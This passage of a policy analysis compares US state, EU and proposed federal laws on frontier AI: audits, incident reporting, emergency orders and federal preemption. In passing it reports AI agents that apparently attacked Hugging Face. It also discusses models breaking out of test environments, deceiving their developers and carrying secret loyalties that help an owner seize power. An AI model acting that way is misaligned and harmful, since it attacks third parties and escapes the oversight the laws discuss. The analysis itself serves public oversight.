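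The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate first passed used California's definition of a covered employee but not its rule on the burden of proof. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, but the state's general employment law protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety, including former employees and some contractors. Staff at AI developers in New York may therefore have protections that the act does not provide. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act.

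### Independent audits

Illinois's law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's legislature included an annual audit in the RAISE Act, but the amendments removed it.

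The Illinois auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, explains any important failures and assesses whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority. The developer must publish the report with a summary within 30 days of receiving it.

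However, the auditor checks whether the company has met its disclosure duties and followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. The company also makes the redactions, and the state is entitled to see only the redacted report. An auditor who found something alarming in a confidential document might be unable to ensure that any official read about it. Illinois should at least give its attorney general the unredacted report.

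Auditors' conflicts of interest are another problem. Illinois bars an auditor if it or the company being audited has a "financial interest" in the other, but it is unclear whether this would stop Accenture from auditing Anthropic, its business partner. California's AB 1405 is clearer because it also covers business relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence.

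AB 1405 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before they sell or carry out an audit of the controls that an AI developer needs to comply with state law. They can't assess their own work or assign anyone who worked on the same subject for the developer in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors can't negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. Earlier drafts would also have barred them from working for the developer for a year afterwards. The final law doesn't, so an auditor could give a developer a favourable report and apply for a job there days later.

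Newsom signed a companion law, SB 813, on the same day in September 2026. It requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents the law as California leading because Washington won't. But the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations.

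Under an early draft of SB 813, developers could volunteer to have their models certified in return for legal protection. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Legislators were right to drop this, because developers would have been paying private bodies for the protection, and bodies that certified generously would have attracted more customers. Under the final law, an audit done to an approved standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case.

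MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported both Californian laws and Illinois's audit requirement. The trade group BSA | The Software Alliance argued that California was creating an auditing regime before the standards and institutions for it existed. But auditors can already check whether a company follows its own procedures, and the long delay before these laws apply gives people time to write better standards.

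The EU's code asks signatories to test their own models and also to have qualified outsiders evaluate them. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for suitable evaluators and found none. The outside evaluation examines the model's dangers, which the Illinois audit does not, so the two would work well together.

### The power to stop a model

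Under these laws, no American state can order a developer to stop using a frontier model merely because the model is dangerous. New York and Illinois do require large developers to file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement mainly covers who the company is, who owns it and whom to contact, and it does not have to show that a model is safe. The New York rule, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, is therefore not a safety licence, although it sounds like a licence when read alone.

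In the version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate first passed, failing to file would cost a developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. That version required private companies to name everyone who owned at least 5%, but publicly traded companies only had to name owners of 50% or more. If "own" refers to shares rather than votes, Meta might not have to name Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the company with a minority of its shares.

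The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model and its source code. If it finds serious problems, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requiring these measures, it can open talks with the developer and make any resulting promises legally binding.

These powers apply only within the European market. The Commission could keep an American AGI from European customers, but the developer's executives could go on using it in California. Losing European sales would be expensive, so the developer would still have a strong reason to fix the problem, though a much weaker one if it no longer needed customers.

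### Fines and who has to pay them

A California court can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including making a false statement about catastrophic risk or failing to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic information, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't.

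Fines in New York rise to $3 million for later violations, according to BillTrack50, as do fines in Illinois. New York's original bill would have allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and spends $500 million on computing to train a model. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which the company earns in about 26 minutes. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the computing cost ($50 million) for a first violation that caused harm or created an imminent danger, and up to 30% ($150 million) for later ones. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide revenue, or $600 million.

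A small fine can still matter, because a judgment that a company had lied about catastrophic risk would embarrass it in front of customers and investors and help anyone else suing it. But a chief executive who expected AGI to be worth trillions of dollars would not change course to avoid a $1 million fine.

### Britain, China and South Korea

The United Kingdom has no law specifically for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests many of them before release, but only with the developers' consent. The Labour government promised in 2024 to put requirements on the developers of the most powerful models but has not yet done so.

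China regulates AI services heavily, but with different aims. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. They must also keep prohibited political content out of the answers. The rules exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, so a Chinese developer could keep an AGI to itself without breaking them, although the state could intervene in many other ways. China has published voluntary guidance on dangers such as loss of control, but has no equivalent of SB 53.

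South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. If a system was trained with at least 10^26 operations and meets certain other criteria, its developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has said it won't impose fines for at least the first year.

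### What has happened under these laws so far

SB 53 has led developers to publish information, including how they manage both internal and released models. But it also encourages them to leave their strongest promises out of their legal frameworks, as OpenAI did, because they can be fined for breaking a promise in the framework but not for omitting one.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation of a breach. It said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that the company's own framework required for a model with high cyberattack capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. No court has ruled on this. If the accusation is correct, the law failed to prevent a breach in its second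 month. OpenAI's reply, if correct, means that a company can defend itself by pointing to the vagueness of rules that it wrote.

California's most important action against a developer is Rob Bonta's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. The suit does not rest on SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, which suggests that the law did not fit the event well. Disclosures under SB 53 may still help prosecutors, because a company's published promises are useful evidence of what it knew it should do.

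It is hard to tell how well developers are complying with the rest of SB 53, because the incident reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of them from January 2027, without identifying companies, and the attorney general will publish a similar one on whistleblowers. If the summary shows very few incidents, that could mean that developers are careful, that they don't report incidents, or that the law defines them too narrowly. In Europe, the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge whether it will use them firmly.

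### How much this should reassure the public

These duties are most useful for judging whether a developer can control its systems. Outsiders no longer have to rely entirely on the word of a chief executive, who now risks a penalty for misleading them about catastrophic risk. Published frameworks also let employees and journalists compare what a company does with what it said it would do. This makes misconduct harder to hide and places little burden on companies that intend to behave well.

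These laws do much less to stop a developer's leaders from abusing AGI. All three states define catastrophic risk much as Obernolte and Trahan's draft does, so their laws too might not cover an obedient model that helped its owner take over a country. A secret loyalty might also fall outside the definition of an incident, which requires the model to deceive its developer. If the chief executive had ordered the loyalty, his lawyers could argue that the developer knew about it and so was not deceived. An engineer who discovered the loyalty would then have a weaker claim to protection under SB 53 for reporting it.

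European law is more promising here because its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A model built to serve one person's political ambitions could fit that definition, but someone would still have to discover that it was built that way.

Governments could escape some of these duties too. SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. These exceptions are sensible, since a state can't run national defence. But a president who wanted obedient military AI could ask for it in a contract, and California's disclosure rules might then not apply to the work where disclosure mattered most.

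Disclosure laws can help voters decide whether they object to a developer holding so much power, provided that voters hear in time and have some way to act, but these laws can't give the developer the public's consent. Under SB 53, much of the most important information goes to officials who can't stop the developer and can't easily tell the public. A better law would let officials act on what developers disclose, for example by suspending a model's internal use when an assessment showed an unacceptable risk. SB 1047 came close to this in 2024, two years before such a power was first needed, at Hugging Face.

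### The complaint about differing state rules

Developers and business groups object that they now face a different law in every state that legislates. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", and BSA made the same complaint about California's audit laws. Each new state adds its own forms, fees and officials. A developer may have to report one incident to three states, with two different deadlines and two different rules for when the reporting period begins.

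The three main laws are nevertheless very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that they share a core template, including definitions and thresholds. A company can usually publish one framework for all three, and reporting every incident within 72 hours of first suspecting it will normally meet California's deadline as well. The companies with the heaviest duties can afford the extra legal staff. California and Illinois also stop their cities and counties from adding their own rules on frontier models.

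The states have tried to accommodate a national standard. California can accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule in place of its own. Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule for its law more broadly, as long as that rule includes a comparable independent audit. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept audits done for similar requirements where practicable, so one audit might eventually satisfy several governments.

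The complaint will become stronger if the laws diverge. New York's new office can write its own regulations. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, among others, advises companies to prepare for the office's first year of enforcement. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", and expects more states to copy California. Ten states could each require a different auditor with access to unreleased models, and every additional person with that access increases the risk of a leak. OpenAI's Chris Lehane made a similar point when he asked for federal standards on auditors' qualifications and security.

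The differences between state laws are a good reason to pass a strong federal law, but a poor reason to remove the state laws before Congress has done so. At present those differences create some paperwork for the largest developers. Without the state laws, no American statute would require those developers to publish a safety framework.

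## What Congress and the White House have done

Since 2025 Congress has argued over whether to override the states' AI laws, but by early December 2026 it had neither done so nor passed a frontier AI law of its own. The override, known as preemption, is what the technology industry and the White House most want from Congress. It has become hard to separate from the question of federal rules, because many Democrats would accept preemption only in return for strong ones, if at all, and the White House wants light ones.

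### Overriding the states without a federal law

In 2025 supporters of preemption put a ten-year freeze on state AI laws into a budget bill, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Some of the 99 might have accepted preemption as part of a wider law, so the vote is stronger evidence of opposition to a freeze on its own than of support for strict regulation. A later attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

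President Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose laws the administration judged "onerous" would also lose access to part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.

An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with a federal statute. That is difficult when Congress has passed no statute on the subject. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, suggested that existing federal rules might override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according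 to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Colorado's case suggests that the administration may be able to weaken state AI laws without winning in court. The Justice Department and Musk's xAI sued over the state's law, and Colorado replaced it in May with a weaker one before any judge had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado may have had other reasons for the change, but a state considering a frontier AI law now has to expect a lawsuit and perhaps a loss of broadband money.

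In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the White House framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The framework has no legal effect unless Congress enacts it.

### The trade offered in June 2026

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that they published on 4 June. It would have stopped states from regulating how developers build models, but not how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that both the limit on states and the audit requirement would have expired after three years unless Congress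 renewed them.

Two technology trade groups liked the draft, but the consumer group Public Citizen and the trade union federation AFL-CIO objected to the freeze. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Some Republicans also objected, including Chip Roy of Texas, who called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that the industry would use the freeze in court to attack other state laws.

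They had some reason to worry, because the freeze reached well beyond catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said the freeze would cover a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarking AI-generated content (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The draft also covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees could have claimed the right to review it, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. The House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the package in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

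Six representatives from both parties introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. OpenAI had just found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, said in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

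The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides developers into three groups. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

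Unlike the June draft, the bill would cover a start-up that trained a frontier model before selling anything. The start-up would have to report incidents and publish information about each model it released. But it would not need a safety framework or an audit, however much it spent, because those requirements would apply only to large developers, and a company counts as one only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test.

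A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise these thresholds, but only Congress could lower them, for example to reduce the compute threshold as algorithms improved.

### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, as they already must in California. The bill improves on California's law by having the under secretary set minimum requirements for the framework's contents. If those requirements were demanding, a developer could no longer comply by writing a framework that committed it to almost nothing.

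Each large developer would also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. The bill is inconsistent about what officials would see. One clause gives them access to a redacted version of the auditor's report, while another requires the developer to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication. Congress should keep the second clause and delete the first.

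The bill's rules on incidents are much better than California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. It would also have to report actual catastrophic harm, and deception by a model that showed a materially higher risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on an internet forum, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of realising what had happened. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer might argue that it had lost control of one test and not of the model.

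Breaking these rules could cost a developer $1 million a day for each violation. A developer that went 30 days without a framework might owe $30 million, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns in about 13 hours. Any state attorney general who opted in would receive the incident reports and could sue to enforce the federal rules. But if the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. A federal government that wanted to protect a favoured developer could therefore bring its own suit and settle on lenient terms.

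### Licensed verifiers

An "independent verification organisation" licensed by the under secretary would also examine very large developers. While the auditor checks whether a company follows its framework, this organisation would assess whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. Its review would include models that the company uses only internally, and it would report to the government and the developer simultaneously at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

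Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the bill for licensing competing verifiers instead of fixing one testing method in law. Fathom says its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill limits that accountability by protecting a verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless somebody proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The main penalty for bad work would be losing its licence. The developer would also choose its own verifier, so a lenient one might attract more customers. Verifiers would report directly to the government, which reduces this risk, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would examine their independence every year.

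The standard that verifiers apply may matter more than who they are. The bill treats a risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Regulators often weigh benefits against risks, but the expected benefits of AGI could be almost unlimited. A developer that expected its model to cure cancer could use this standard to justify a considerable chance of disaster, and the people exposed to that chance would have no say. A fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe would leave less room for such arguments, though it would be harder to measure.

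The verifier could recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to explain what it intended to do about them. The bill doesn't require the developer to adopt them, though the under secretary might be able to write rules that do.

### The commerce secretary's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. No current American law on frontier models lets an official stop a dangerous model. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't escape the order by distilling the model into a new one.

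The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which could last up to 45 days. He would have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. To continue the restriction, he would then need a final order based on a written finding. That order would last 90 days, and he could renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. Companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, and individuals who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

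No court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. Delaying review makes sense if a model is about to do serious damage. But current leads last only a few months, so a secretary who favoured one company could erase as much as half of a rival's three-month lead before a judge looked at the facts. The secretary could also appoint the officer who ran the hearing. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, which would make abuse easier to notice but wouldn't prevent it.

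The president can fire the secretary at will, and the secretary deals constantly with the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are already investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions. Nobody has proved that they did. It would be safer to give this power to an independent commission, or to a judge who had to approve a provisional order within a few days.

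The bill would usefully limit the president by making these orders the only way for anyone in the federal government to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A president could still give another reason for acting against a developer. The bill also would not stop a president from misusing a model that a developer had willingly provided, because its definition of catastrophic risk, like the June draft's, excludes lawful federal activity.

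### What section 9(b) would do to the states

Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the provision's targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI. Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue, because it relies on laws that apply to every business.

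The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the June draft's freeze, but it would last until Congress repealed it. At a panel on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised the bill for overriding states for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He seems to have had the earlier draft in mind, but his objection is stronger against preemption with no end date.

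Three problems in the drafting could leave developers with fewer duties than they have today:

- Section 9(b) protects every company that builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. A state could not require incident reports about catastrophic risks from a developer just below the threshold, and the federal government would not require them either.
- The bill sets no later start date for preemption, but developers would have a year to publish their first frameworks and hire auditors. State frameworks could lapse before federal ones existed.
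- It is unclear whether "new" obligations include those in laws that states have already passed. The sponsors intend them to, but a court would have to decide.

The clause also covers any state requirement, based on catastrophic risk, that a developer get approval before training or releasing a model, so states could not set up a licensing system. It may not cover a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, because such a ban requires no disclosure, audit or report. A state that lost its disclosure law might therefore try a stricter law.

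### Trahan's rewrite

On 19 November, after her party won control of Congress, Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not published the full text by the end of November.

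| | June draft | FRONTIER Act (July) | Trahan's outline (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would override | Those regulating how developers build models | New duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Only those less protective than the federal law |
| How long | Three years, unless renewed | No end date | Not yet published |
| Outside checks | Audit every six months | Yearly audit, plus a verifier's report every six months for the largest developers | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement |

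Floor preemption would remove most of the risk of a weak federal law replacing a stronger state one. Industry objects that companies would still face different rules in different states. It would also be hard to decide which law protects people more. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, but California protects whistleblowers and the July bill doesn't mention them. A judge who compared the laws clause by clause would keep California's whistleblower rules, while one who compared them as a whole might strike down both California provisions or neither. The final text should require a clause-by-clause comparison.

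The duties on recursive self-improvement may be the most valuable addition, because officials now depend on what companies volunteer about it. Regular audits would let the government follow the trend instead of relying on a single estimate like METR's, and would be less drastic than the bans on self-improvement that some politicians propose. But an audit every six or 12 months could miss an intelligence explosion that lasted three months, so the law would also need to require companies to report any sharp acceleration in research immediately.

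### Kill switches and other proposals

Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of advanced AI to keep a working way to shut down their systems, which could include cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown if a system caused certain catastrophes, Crowell & Moring report.

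Requiring a shutdown switch in advance is sensible, since OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. But a switch controlled by the developer would not restrain its chief executive or stop a stolen copy of the model. A shutdown order that comes only after a catastrophe would also be late. The two bills might conflict if Congress passed both as they stand, because the FRONTIER Act would block any other federal power to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe unless the law granting that power expressly referred to the Act.

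Several proposals would make developers pay for damage instead. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. Trahan has a similar bill. These bills would help a company like Hugging Face, but lawsuits are a poor remedy for a seizure of power.

Other senators have published frameworks. Mark Warner wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead the testing and verification of models, and would ban software meant to bypass their safety controls. Maria Cantwell would have developers promptly report serious incidents, including unsafe recursive self-improvement. Her proposal overlaps with Trahan's rewrite, which suggests that Democrats in both chambers could agree on reporting rules fairly quickly.

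### The administration's preference for voluntary rules

The administration has its own voluntary system for reviewing frontier models. Under an order Trump signed in June 2026, developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before its planned release. They also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. Giving defenders a head start is a good idea, and it resembles what Forethought recommended for hacking tools. But the system does little about a model that a developer never intends to release.

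On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit. The accord may still have done some good, since OpenAI cited it when it admitted outside evaluators in November. A developer that broke it would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure, but this will deter developers only while the president cares about the accord.

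The administration prefers this approach partly because it believes that the first country to get superintelligence will have a lasting advantage, and that a law slowing American developers by even a few months could give that advantage to China. Voluntary arrangements can also change as quickly as the technology does. Supporters of a single national standard argue that state laws make companies spend money on lawyers instead of on building things.

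The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, of which there were 131 in 2025 alone, so it is little help in judging the cost of three similar laws for the richest developers. Matt Schruers, who heads the group, makes a better argument when he points to state online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but limit the personal data they may keep to do so. The frontier laws do not yet contradict each other in this way.

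Trump also doubts the danger. Two days after Dario Amodei called for slower development, Trump asked on Truth Social when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax". He is right that the request is unusual, and companies sometimes want rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. But an industry's warning about its own product, made at some cost to its business, is stronger evidence than an assurance that the product is safe.

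The argument about China is the strongest of these, and it works best against a long pause or slow licensing. It is much weaker against incident reports and audits, which require few of a developer's engineers and don't have to delay a release.

### Federal investigations

Federal authorities can also investigate developers without a new law. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. In the Senate, Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the attack in September.

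Congressional investigations will probably multiply. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and allied groups have said they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, chip exports to China and the government's use of AI for surveillance. Senator Ed Markey joked that his colleagues would "need to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. A committee with subpoena power can question executives under oath and demand internal documents that developers now give only to evaluators they have chosen. It could tell voters whether OpenAI's safety committee knew about the incidents that preceded the attack, though it can't fine a company or stop a model.

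### The new Congress and the president's veto

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They take over in January 2027, when every bill the old Congress has not passed will lapse and have to be reintroduced. That includes the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte had hoped would get a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December as part of a larger package.

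The incoming leaders have promised more oversight than legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, would not rule out a special committee on AI, but some future committee chairs are lobbying against it to keep their own authority over the subject. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has not said whether he supports a joint committee of both chambers. The dispute matters because dividing a bill among several committees can delay it considerably, as happened with the June draft.

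Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House and wants federal safety standards with independent verification, fines and whistleblower protections. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and to investigate incidents quickly.

The Democrats' main obstacle is the president. They hold 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so they would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The 99 to 1 vote of 2025 shows that Republicans will sometimes oppose the industry on AI, but they were then defending the states against a freeze on state AI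 laws. Voting for new federal rules over Trump's objection would be much harder for them.

A deal is possible, because Trump wants to preempt state AI laws and only Congress can reliably do that. The first version of Trahan's bill might have tempted him, since it would have overridden state laws on frontier AI in exchange for audits and emergency orders. Her revised version gives him much less reason to sign. Democrats could offer to override stronger state laws for a few years if the federal rules were strict enough, but many of them would see that as giving up the only protections that now exist.

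Congress could also attach safety rules to a bill that the president badly wants. In late 2026 House leaders of both parties supported adding chip export limits to the annual defence bill. Trump might veto a defence bill containing AI safety rules, as he vetoed one in December 2020 over other provisions. Congress overrode that veto nine days later, with many Republican votes.

If neither route works, the states are likely to act first. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won attorney general's offices in five more states, including Texas and Ohio. Fiefia, who is moving to Utah's Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill there. Federal legislators could wait for another president, but Trump's term runs until January 2029, and Demis Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029.
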